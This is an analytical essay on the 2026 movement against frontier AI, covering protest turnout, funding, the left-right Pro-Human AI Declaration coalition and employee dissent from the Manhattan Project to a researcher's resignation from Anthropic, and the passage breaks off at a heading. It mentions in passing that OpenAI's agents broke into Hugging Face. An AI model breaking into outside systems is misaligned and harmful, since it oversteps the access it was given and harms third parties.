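The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, writing that the people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post passed 100 million views on X in a day, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. PauseAI's weekly volunteer sign-ups had already doubled to about 100 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and they reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. The Guardian reported these sign-up figures, which presumably come from PauseAI itself.

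The September figure is a large jump for PauseAI, but it is only about seven volunteers per million views. The ratio is crude, because one person can account for many views and Coxon was not recruiting for anyone. Foot reports a much bigger response, saying that "tens of thousands" signed up to the campaign in a few days. The two figures probably measure different acts, since signing up takes a minute and volunteering can take every weekend. Olson's theory predicts that fewer people will take part when doing so requires more time and effort.

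A few people gave up a great deal. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put her degree on hold to work against AI and helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned. Miller suspended his doctorate at Oxford. Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, said many volunteers had suddenly decided to give far more time. In Granovetter's terms, these people have very low thresholds, and a movement needs such people to join first.

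The surge was less visible on the street. On 17 September, nine days after the warning, about two dozen people rallied outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). The rally took place on a Thursday morning, when most people are at work.

### The October walkout

Irreplaceable tried to turn the new alarm into action across the United States with its National Walkout to Freeze AI on 20 October. It first listed 18 partner organisations, including the Sunrise Movement, Women's March, Public Citizen, National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race. The list later grew to 22. Such a list can reassure people who will join only if many others do, but it does not show how many members each partner brought.

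The organisers aimed for more than 100 colleges, according to Protos. On the eve of the walkout they expected more than 50 locations, and KQED afterwards counted 50 cities and campuses. Its reporter saw about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. At Purchase College, north of New York City, the walkout drew "dozens" of students, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). If each of the 50 sites had 20 to 100 people, the national total was 1,000 to 5,000, but that is a guess based on two sites. Irreplaceable compared the walkout with the 1982 nuclear freeze rally, which it says drew a million people.

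Protesters at all the sites demanded a freeze, but they often came because of issues that affected them more directly. WTXL reported that students at Florida A&M University, working with the group Dream Defenders, focused on AI surveillance, and that one also objected to software that rejects job applicants. In Denver, protesters stood outside the state's utilities regulator and called for a statewide moratorium and strict rules for data centres. The organiser at the Colorado School of Mines told Denver7 about climate damage and computing students who feared they had trained for jobs that were disappearing.

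Organisers in Boston expected students from seven universities and colleges, including Harvard and MIT, to join a walkout calling for a freeze on AI development (Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026)). There the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association asked for "educators, not ed-tech", a classroom demand that a freeze on frontier models would not meet. Letting each site choose its own emphasis probably raised attendance, because people with a local grievance had a reason to come even if the national demand was unlikely to succeed. It also makes it hard to infer support for a freeze from the turnout.

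### Marches in London and rallies before the Shenzhen summit

Organisers have a motive to exaggerate their numbers, since a bigger crowd gets more people past their thresholds for joining next time. PauseAI seems not to have exaggerated after the London march of 28 February. PauseAI (2026) claimed more than 300 marchers, close to Transformer's figure, and the British branch later gave the number as "around 300" in its review, *One year of PauseAI UK*. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer's recollection of the march, describes "thousands" of marchers, which the other counts contradict.

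Miller said in February that each of PauseAI's protests was bigger than the last. That was roughly true, as attendance grew from two people in 2023 to 300 in 2026. It is harder to confirm that the march on 21 November, from the BBC's offices to Downing Street, continued the trend. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reports "hundreds", as does Yeni Şafak, and the two accounts are so similar that they probably share a source. "Hundreds" could mean fewer people than in February or three times as many, but it rules out growth as large as that in September sign-ups, which were nearly seven times the August rate.

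In San Francisco, where the figures are easier to compare, Stop the AI Race drew a smaller crowd after the most alarming months of the year than before them. Nearly 200 people marched in March and about 400 on 11 July, before news of the Hugging Face break-in. About 150 came to its rally on 14 November, according to an AFP report in La Nación, *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. The protesters demanded that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence at their summit in Shenzhen the following week.

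The group held rallies in about 20 cities that day. About 100 people marched in Paris, according to Clémence Peyrot, who directs the French PauseAI group. Spreading out brings more local news coverage and spares people a long journey. But if Granovetter is right, 20 crowds of 100 will not attract someone who would join only a crowd of 1,000. Katia Bravo, a Berkeley student at the San Francisco rally, told AFP that the movement might sound like a whisper, but that enough people whispering together would make a lot of noise (Enikos).

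### Who pays for the protests

Some of the money for these groups comes from people who work in the AI industry. Pull The Plug, which had about 300 members in autumn 2026, told the Guardian that its backer is an anonymous person who works in the industry. Its website lists a team of five and mentions income from memberships, foundations and individuals (Pull The Plug's *About Us*). If all five are paid, subscriptions from 300 members would cover little of their salaries, so the group may depend heavily on its larger donors.

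A group with one main donor may have to stop work if that donor loses interest. A donor from the industry may also own shares that would lose value if the campaign succeeded. Pull The Plug shows no obvious sign of restraint, since its members have disrupted events with speakers from Nvidia, OpenAI and Amazon. But outsiders cannot check whether its donor sets limits or which company the money came from.

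J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found in 1986 that most foundation money for the US civil rights movement arrived after protests had begun, and went mainly to professional organisations rather than the local groups that had started the protests. The foundations influenced which parts of the movement grew, though they neither created it nor bought it off. Donors could skew AI activism in the same way, without giving any instructions, by funding groups that share their priorities.

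Irreplaceable's known founders come from climate, civil rights and union groups, but Protos cites an announcement to the effective altruism community that describes it as originating from the Center for AI Safety. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and they have long funded research on extinction risk. Both accounts could be true. At the October walkout, people at the local sites talked more about surveillance, jobs and data centres than about extinction risk, which suggests that the centre, if it did help to start Irreplaceable, did not impose its own priority on them.

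Within the movement, the more common complaint is too little money. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) argues that donors have badly underfunded grassroots groups compared with the rest of AI safety, and that scarcity makes the groups too cautious to act. Gates founded one of these groups, Humans in Control, so has an interest in the conclusion but also knows the finances better than most. Gates wants new money within weeks. Only a few rich donors could provide it that fast, which would leave the groups more dependent on them. Thousands of small subscriptions would be safer, but they are slow to collect, and people free ride on donations as they do on marches.

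## How groups that disagree on most things join forces

A campaign that struggles to recruit individuals can try to ally with organisations that already have members. The American Federation of Teachers, a union, has about 1.8 million members, while Pull The Plug has 300. But large organisations have their own aims, and the people worried about AI include evangelical leaders and progressive Democrats who oppose each other on abortion, taxes and Donald Trump.

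### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

People can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an incompletely theorised agreement. The philosopher Jacques Maritain saw this in 1947, when he took part in UNESCO's work on human rights before the UN adopted its Universal Declaration. He recalled that someone was amazed that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they did agree, "but on condition that no one asks us why". Such an agreement holds until a case arises that the rule does not cover. For example, a teachers' union and a group worried about extinction can both demand safety tests for new AI models, but a model that passes the tests and can do a teacher's job may satisfy the safety group and will not satisfy the union.

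Sometimes one side's reason is money. In 1983 the economist and former regulator Bruce Yandle described an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists" behind laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without competition from the shops. The two groups did not have to meet, and a politician could please both while citing only the Baptists' moral reasons.

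Yandle also noticed that the bootleggers cared about the details of the law. They needed a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, but a law that stopped people drinking would have ruined them. Similarly, environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States both backed 1970s rules that in effect made new power stations fit scrubbers, which clean the smoke. A simple limit on emissions would have let the stations switch to cleaner western coal instead.

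The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to AI in 2023. He cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and AI executives as the bootleggers, who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors. He has his own interest, since he invests in such competitors. His charge is more convincing for compulsory tests and licences than for a ban on superintelligence. Large companies can easily afford tests and licences that might bankrupt a start-up, but a ban would forbid what the largest companies are trying to build. Campaigners who ask for licensing therefore have more reason to worry about which companies quietly support them. Unions and artists openly say that they have money at stake too.

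### The work of brokers

People who distrust each other rarely start negotiating on their own. Sociologists call someone who connects them a broker. In *Dynamics of Contention* (2001), Doug McAdam, Sidney Tarrow and Charles Tilly argued that brokerage is one of the main ways protest spreads beyond the people who began it. A broker can vouch for each side to the other and find out privately what each would accept, so neither has to make a public offer and risk a humiliating refusal.

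Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute did much of the work of bringing opposing groups together behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration, published in March 2026. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that Tegmark talked for months with Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers. She found that the institute's ideas closely matched the rules her union had proposed for AI in schools. Tegmark also invited Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, to a trial meeting in Manhattan and then to the main one. Allen could vouch for the project to an audience that would not have listened to a teachers' union.

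Local people who can connect different groups also matter. Mickle's *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* describes Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, Texas, who invited the leader of an AI safety nonprofit to speak at his church after hearing that an AI companion had nearly wrecked a friend's marriage. He has since talked about AI at other churches and helped write educational materials for religious leaders. The nonprofit would probably have had trouble reaching those congregations on its own.

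### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

About 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026, without knowing who else was coming until they arrived. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union officials, Trump supporters and people who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president. The Future of Life Institute convened the meeting and deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, told Nguyen that companies' views tend to dominate such events because of the companies' size and money. The institute had involved the industry in 2017, when Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the principles for AI research that came out of its conference in Asilomar, California.

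Leaving out the companies made agreement easier, because the guests all blamed them for something. At least 94% of those present approved each position in the declaration, but the institute had chosen whom to invite.

Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives a count of 34 principles under five headings: human control of AI, concentrated power, family life and other human experience, personal liberty, and the duties of AI companies. The institute's announcement, Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), gives 33. The difference is probably because a text dated to the New Orleans meeting lists "capability honesty" under two headings.

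Many of the principles are easy to sign because they leave the difficult choices open. For example, they call for everyone to share in the prosperity that AI creates, without specifying whether through taxes, wages or cheaper goods. Liberty covers free speech and religious practice, so it appeals to both civil libertarians and churches. According to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so a member who dislikes one can still sign. The New Orleans text omits copyright, electricity bills and water, although these issues bring many people to protests.

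Other principles are specific enough to hurt a company, such as safety tests for chatbots before release, labels on AI-generated content, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. One repeats the conditional prohibition on superintelligence from the institute's 2025 statement. The institute persuaded a teachers' union and an evangelical network to endorse this demand, its most ambitious, at least in spirit, by placing it among 33 others.

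On the left, membership organisations signed, including the teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America and the consumer group Public Citizen. Much of the support from Trump's side came from media figures such as Bannon and Glenn Beck, who signed as individuals. They can reach millions of listeners, but they have no members to instruct and can drop the cause in a single broadcast. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, signed as an organisation. The think tank wrongly listed the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, as a signatory, and early press reports repeated the error. The actual signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body.

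The table sets out what the main kinds of supporter want. The last column is partly an inference from their public positions.

| Supporters | What they fear | What they want | What they would probably refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump-aligned populists | Rule by technology billionaires, lost jobs, harm to children | Government approval of powerful models | An open break with Trump |
| Religious and family conservatives | Machines replacing family, faith and human relationships | Protection for children, no legal personhood for AI | Letting secular technologists set moral rules |
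| Unions | Employers using AI to replace or control workers | A say over AI at work, limits in schools | Safety rules that ignore jobs |
| Progressives | Concentrated wealth, surveillance | Liability for companies, democratic control | Child-safety laws that require mass identity checks |
| AI safety groups | Human extinction or loss of control | A halt to superintelligence | A deal limited to present harms |

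Each group can also explain the declaration to its followers differently. The online campaign group Ekō, on its sign-up page *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, presents it as a fight against billionaires such as Musk and Altman, who it says want to get "even more filthy rich". Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies told Hardin's readers that Silicon Valley and the federal government were engaged in a "transhumanist project" to replace the human person and the family. Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human limits. Few of Ekō's followers are likely to use that word, but they can support the same list.

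The Future of Life Institute tested the principles in February by giving 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements (*New Poll*, 2026). Of these voters, 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and even the least popular principle, against monopolies, won 69% support. The slogans divide voters much less than most politics does, but the results are weak evidence of support for any law, because hardly anyone would choose to lose control of AI and the question did not cover what voters would give up to keep it.

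### Conservatives and churches

Hostility to AI on the American right predates the declaration. At the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller called for a literal holy war against AI developers. He later confronted Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, from the floor and said that the AI industry shared almost no ideas with national conservatism. Nearly every speaker was suspicious of the industry, though some accepted that AI could be useful. Toscano even proposed working with trade unions, which he said had long experience of confronting new technology. Four months later, conservatives and union officials were drafting principles together.

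The religious arguments vary too. Bannon told Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026) that building AI meant "summoning the demon" and could not be undone. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute worries that chatbots could open people to evil influences, but she wants the United States to develop AI for medicine and transport and stay ahead of its adversaries. She could support PauseAI on children or superintelligence, but the general halt it seeks would conflict with her aim of keeping the United States ahead.

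On 18 May 2026, more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him in a letter to make the government test and approve the most powerful AI models before release. Axios' *Scoop* names Bannon among the signatories, along with Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump. Kremer leads Humans First, the conservative group that organised the letter. The letter compared powerful AI to aircraft and nuclear systems, citing the danger of biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. It also praised Trump's leadership and called compulsory approval a form of "America First", presenting support for regulation as loyalty to him.

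The White House, by contrast, mostly wanted light regulation. A few days later, Trump abruptly cancelled a signing ceremony for an order on AI regulation. According to Democracy Now!, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had reportedly warned him about the rules. The letter had given Trump political cover to act, but the businessmen seem to have had more influence that week.

The Catholic Church took up the issue at the same time. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, or formal teaching letter, to AI. He signed "Magnifica humanitas" on the 135th anniversary of "Rerum novarum" (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). That earlier letter, in which Leo XIII defended private property and workers' right to form associations, remains the starting point of modern Catholic teaching on labour. The date links AI to the social conflicts of the industrial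 revolution. According to LaPresse (2026), the new encyclical was published on 25 May and has five chapters and 245 points. In it, Leo XIV warns of "new forms of dehumanisation" and says no machine can replace humanity in its splendour (LaPresse, 2026).

The encyclical gives Catholics a religious reason to care about AI, but it does not make the Church a member of any campaign. The Vatican was more open to the industry than the organisers in New Orleans had been. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the presentation of the encyclical, according to Wikipedia's article *Magnifica Humanitas*.

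### Whether a common enemy unites people

Many people assume that a shared threat makes rivals forget their quarrels. The best-known evidence is a 1954 study in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys aged about 11 to a summer camp at Robbers Cave, Oklahoma. They divided the boys into two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, and kept them apart for about a week. The groups then competed for prizes and quickly became hostile, burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins.

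Bringing the Rattlers and Eagles together for meals only led to food fights. The researchers then set tasks that neither group could manage alone, such as restoring the camp's water supply and pulling a stalled truck. Hostility faded over several of these tasks. The share of the Rattlers' friends who were Eagles rose from about 6% to 36%, and the share of the Eagles' friends who were Rattlers rose from about 8% to 23%.

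These tasks gave the boys a shared goal more than a shared enemy, although the staff suggested that vandals had damaged the water supply. Sherif had tried using a shared enemy at an earlier camp, where he had rival groups form a joint team against boys from elsewhere. The groups cooperated, but he disliked the method because it spread the conflict to more people.

Robbers Cave is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It had no control group, and the boys were all white, Protestant and middle class. The psychologist Michael Billig pointed out that the experimenters were a third group that had arranged both the conflict and its solution. Gina Perry, who studied Sherif's archives for *The Lost Boys* (2018), described an earlier attempt in 1953 that Sherif abandoned. The boys stayed friendly across the two groups and suspected the adults of manipulating them. The Robbers Cave tasks also took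 hours and had obvious results, whereas restraining AI may take years, and nobody can show a coalition's members that they prevented a catastrophe.

In "Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?" (*American Psychologist*, 2020), Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray tested the idea that robots might make differences of race and religion seem smaller by reminding people what all humans have in common. They called this sense of shared humanity panhumanism.

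Six studies, with 3,312 participants in total, examined whether the rise of robot workers affects prejudice between human groups. In the first, people who were more anxious about robot workers were less anxious about human groups other than their own. This was only a correlation, so in the next three studies some participants were prompted to think about the growing robot workforce. These participants expressed less prejudice, were more willing to accept members of other groups as leaders or relatives, and paid workers from different groups more equally in an economic simulation. The last two studies suggested that panhumanism, a sense of what all humans have in common, explained the effect.

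The six studies averaged about 550 people each. With that many people split evenly between two conditions, an experiment has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. A difference that small would be hard to notice in an individual, so a statistically significant result in a study of this size need not mean a large effect. The studies also measured what people said or chose shortly after thinking about robots, whereas a coalition needs people to cooperate for years.

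Other research found the opposite. Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz reported in the same year that people who worried more about automation tended to have more negative views of immigrants. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) found that western European workers more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to vote for the radical right. Jackson and his colleagues accept that automation can increase hostility. The findings are compatible if robots unite people when they seem alien to all humans but divide them when they have to compete for the remaining jobs. A campaign about job losses could therefore set some of its potential supporters against each other.

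These experiments fit the present coalition only loosely, because its main enemy is human. Mickle found that the critics shared a distrust of technology companies and expected the rich to collect the profits. Jon Stokes, who builds AI tools, argues in Blaze Media's magazine that left and right both talk about water, electricity and jobs mainly to weaken the same few billionaires. He probably underestimates how much farmers worry about their wells, but he is right that "tech bros" are a convenient shared target. They might become a less useful target if some of those billionaires changed their politics or began to support regulation.

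### Where the alliance breaks

Humans First began as an attempt to unite left and right in one organisation. In March 2026 it held a meeting in a Manhattan church, attended by nearly 75 people, from Trump supporters to environmentalists, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. They discussed a pledge for politicians to refuse money from the large AI companies. But Spitfire News noted that the audience seemed mostly liberal and that all three speakers had backgrounds in left-wing organising, while Joe Allen sat in a back corner and did not speak.

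A month later, Humans First announced that it was now a group of "grassroots conservatives" led by Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner, in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), that the original plan was a great idea in theory, but that the left and right used different language and worked in completely different ways. The split ended the mixed organisation but not cooperation on AI, since Humans First still wanted tougher rules. It may even have helped, because a letter from loyal conservatives could get a hearing from Trump when one from former Harris campaigners could not.

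The New York meeting also exposed a disagreement about surveillance. Humans First supported a Florida bill that would stop children having accounts with AI companions without a parent's consent. To enforce such a law, companies might have to check the identity documents of adults as well as children. Yet nearly everyone in the room raised a hand when asked if they worried about mass surveillance. Allen dismissed the objection to age checks when Spitfire News raised it. The declaration contains principles on both child protection and privacy, but no rule for choosing between them when they conflict. Progressives also risk helping to pass a law that Trump's officials or a Republican governor would then enforce.

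Warnings of extinction also divide people. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that talk of catastrophe does not make readers care less about present harms, but some activists still distrust people who raise it. The Spitfire News reporter suspected that warnings of extinction help the largest companies get the policies they want, and was uneasy when organisers at the meeting said that AI could kill everyone. Somebody who believes that these warnings help the companies will not want to stand behind a banner about extinction, even beside people who share their anger at them.

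The difference between regulation and prohibition has caused less trouble so far because the declaration includes both. A requirement to test chatbots before release makes sense only if companies will keep releasing them. If Congress offered a strict licensing law in exchange for campaigners dropping the demand to halt superintelligence, unions and parents' groups might reasonably accept, since the law would address most of what worries them. PauseAI would probably see it as a permit to continue the most dangerous work. No legislature has yet forced the coalition to choose.

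Opponents have focused on funding. During the meeting in Manhattan, Sacks shared an essay in which the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel claimed that effective altruists had created Humans First to sell regulation to conservatives. Sacks's post drew more than 21 million views. The Center for AI Safety did set up the group, and Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, told NBC News that the centre had lent the group money, to be repaid from donations. According to the Washington Examiner, early funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Kremer says that Moskovitz had not given to the centre for several years and that her group has taken no money from him.

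The loan shows that safety advocates helped to start Humans First, but it is poor evidence that they still control it. Kremer's group now describes itself as conservative, a label a progressive donor would be unlikely to choose. Even so, the accusation that safety advocates control the group hurts conservatives more than their partners, because conservatives' followers already distrust liberal donors. Publishing the terms of the loan and the names of large donors would be a better answer than insisting on independence.

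Party loyalty may damage these coalitions more than any argument about AI. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas surveyed more than 5,000 people at US antiwar protests between 2007 and 2009. They found that Democrats left the movement after their party won power, although the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan continued. Many had apparently been protesting against George W. Bush as much as against the wars. Progressives who dislike AI partly because Trump protects the industry could leave in the same way under a Democratic president. Trump's supporters already have to choose between loyalty to him and opposition to his AI policy, and some have opposed the policy. Allen told Spitfire News that it was the reason he did not support Trump, and the signatories of the May letter publicly asked the president to change it.

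### Influence or a shallow agreement

Weingarten thinks the alliance gets its power from its breadth. Her union could have pressed for child safety by itself, she told Nguyen, but legislators would be much more nervous if several unions, religious organisations and some political opponents made the same demand. A legislator can guess what a teachers' union will say and may already have decided to ignore it. A demand that both the union and Bannon support is harder to dismiss as partisan.

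Research on Congress gives her some support. Geoffrey Lorenz (2020) examined more than 4,000 bills and found that committees were more likely to consider those backed by a wide range of interests. Popular bills attract varied supporters anyway, so the breadth of support may not have caused all of the difference. A clearer example is the US Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 to remove a proposed block on state AI laws. Bannon's allies, child-safety groups and Democratic officials had all opposed the block, some to protect children and others to defend states' rights.

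That vote suited a mixed alliance unusually well, because its members only had to agree on what they opposed. To write a new law, they would have to agree on a regulator, penalties and exceptions. Suzanne Staggenborg (1986) found a related problem in the US abortion rights movement. Its organisations worked together when they faced an urgent threat or a rare opportunity, but tended to quarrel over money and members once the urgency passed.

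Bovard told the National Conservatism conference that coalitions are "only means, not ends". She is wary of them because she believes conservatives spent thirty years allied with libertarians who did not share their values. A coalition whose members have different values can threaten a legislator before a single vote, but it is badly suited to the years of detailed bargaining that follow. Allen put more faith in the public, telling the New Orleans meeting that people could inspire a pro-human movement but not engineer one.

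## Scientists and AI company employees as opponents

AI company employees know what happens inside their laboratories, whereas a teachers' union can worry legislators but lacks that knowledge. Employees can disclose what their company keeps secret, refuse particular work, or resign. Even when they only repeat what campaigners already say, the public may believe them more readily, because they understand the technology and usually have money to lose by speaking.

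The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers take a complaint more seriously if they think the person might otherwise leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about the organisation's faults tend to go first, so it loses its best critics. Loyalty makes some of them stay long enough to argue.

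Few people know how to train a frontier model, so AI companies have good reason to keep them happy. But secrecy terms and pay in shares weaken these employees' position. They usually have to stay for a set period before they own the shares, and after that a slowdown could cost them money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise never to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI withdrew the threat to take the shares after journalists exposed it. That June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection against retaliation. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies.

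Workers whom a company can easily replace have the least power. Google fired about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. AI researchers may also become easier to replace, since they are automating their own work. Anthropic said that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. People still decided what to build, so Anthropic could not have replaced 80% of its engineers, but a strike would probably hurt the company less each year.

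### The atomic scientists

When James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, joined the American atomic bomb project in Chicago in 1942, he obtained a promise that he could present his views on the bomb's use to someone senior in government. He used it in June 1945, when he and six colleagues argued in the Franck Report that the United States would lose the world's trust and start an arms race if it used the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island instead. Within a week, four of the project's leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

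Leo Szilard, another physicist at the Chicago laboratory, then gathered 70 signatures, including his own, on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard detailed surrender terms and refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, delayed the petition, and Truman probably never saw it. The scientists also disagreed with each other. In a poll of 150 of them at Chicago that July, 46% chose the most popular option, a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender.

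Joseph Rotblat quit the Los Alamos laboratory in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and his departure made no difference to the project.

After Hiroshima the scientists were much more successful. The May-Johnson bill of October 1945, which the War Department drafted, would have let serving military officers run atomic energy and set long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. Oppenheimer and some other famous physicists supported it. Less well-known scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos organised against it, formed a federation, and went to Washington to lobby Congress and brief reporters. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, and in August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put a civilian commission in charge.

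The scientists knew little more during the campaign than they had at the time of the petition, but their situation had changed. They could now talk about the bomb in public, and reporters wanted to hear from them. Congress was still undecided, whereas Szilard had appealed to officials who had all but decided. In July 1945 the bomb was already built, so refusing to work could not have stopped it, but a year later the government still needed scientists to run its laboratories. The scientists were also asking for less, since civilian control still allowed the United States to make more bombs. The act kept strict secrecy and gave the military a formal advisory role. The scientists' larger hope of international control failed with the Baruch Plan.

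In 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries on both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Rotblat helped to organise the conferences that followed, where scientists could privately discuss arms control proposals that diplomats were not ready to raise. Unlike most protesters, participants could take an idea straight to officials at home, but they depended on those officials wanting advice.

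### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon use AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage, under a programme called Project Maven. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work. The number of signatures later reached about 4,000, roughly 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, and about a dozen people resigned. In June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and it then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

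The employees had made one demand, which Google could meet on its own, and the contract was worth little compared with the engineers Google might lose. But the Pentagon continued the work with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles.

A protest at one company is weak if a rival will take the work. Employees of Google and OpenAI wrote a joint letter to address this problem after Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the US Department of War that their own companies were reportedly negotiating to accept. They accused officials of trying "to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They wanted employees at each company to know where those at the other stood, which could make it easier for both to refuse.

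### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of more companies signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, possibly faster than people can understand or control the results.

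On the day the letter was published, akrolsmir (2026) copied its list of 1,134 signatories in *Pacing the Frontier*, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026). Nearly a quarter of the original signatories (267) withheld their names, which is striking given that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within about a day.

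thezvi relays an estimate that the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of the staff at Google's AI operation, or about 4% of the three together. That is close to the share of Google's workforce that protested against Maven, but the two letters had little else in common. The Maven letter asked an employer to give up a contract, whereas Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed "Pacing the Frontier" himself, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause".

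Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused the letter's signatories of "softpedaling". He objected to phrases such as "address emerging risks", which readers might take to mean the recent hacking incidents when many signatories meant the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought a blunter letter would not have attracted so many senior signatories. thezvi is probably right, but the ambiguity makes the letter poor evidence of how many signatories fear extinction.

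### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic six weeks after signing "Pacing the Frontier". He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He had moved to Anthropic because it was known for its work on safety, and he found those efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But he came to believe that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

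Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. This made it hard to accuse him of promoting the company. He disclosed his colleagues' beliefs, not a hidden accident or a broken rule. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes his claim that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press "express fear privately". He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors.

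Outsiders cannot check private conversations, but one colleague backed Coxon openly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's public agreement from inside the company made each other more credible.

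Coxon also explained why people who feared the technology kept building it. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translated into Turkish, he wrote that many at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it but thought nobody else would act responsibly, so they wanted to build the technology first. He was fairly hopeful about an agreement between the American laboratories, because the attack on Hugging Face had made one more feasible, and he urged other researchers to "call for different conditions".

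Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees, so Coxon's departure did not slow it down. But Coxon left publicly, unlike Rotblat, and many people volunteered for PauseAI that week.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

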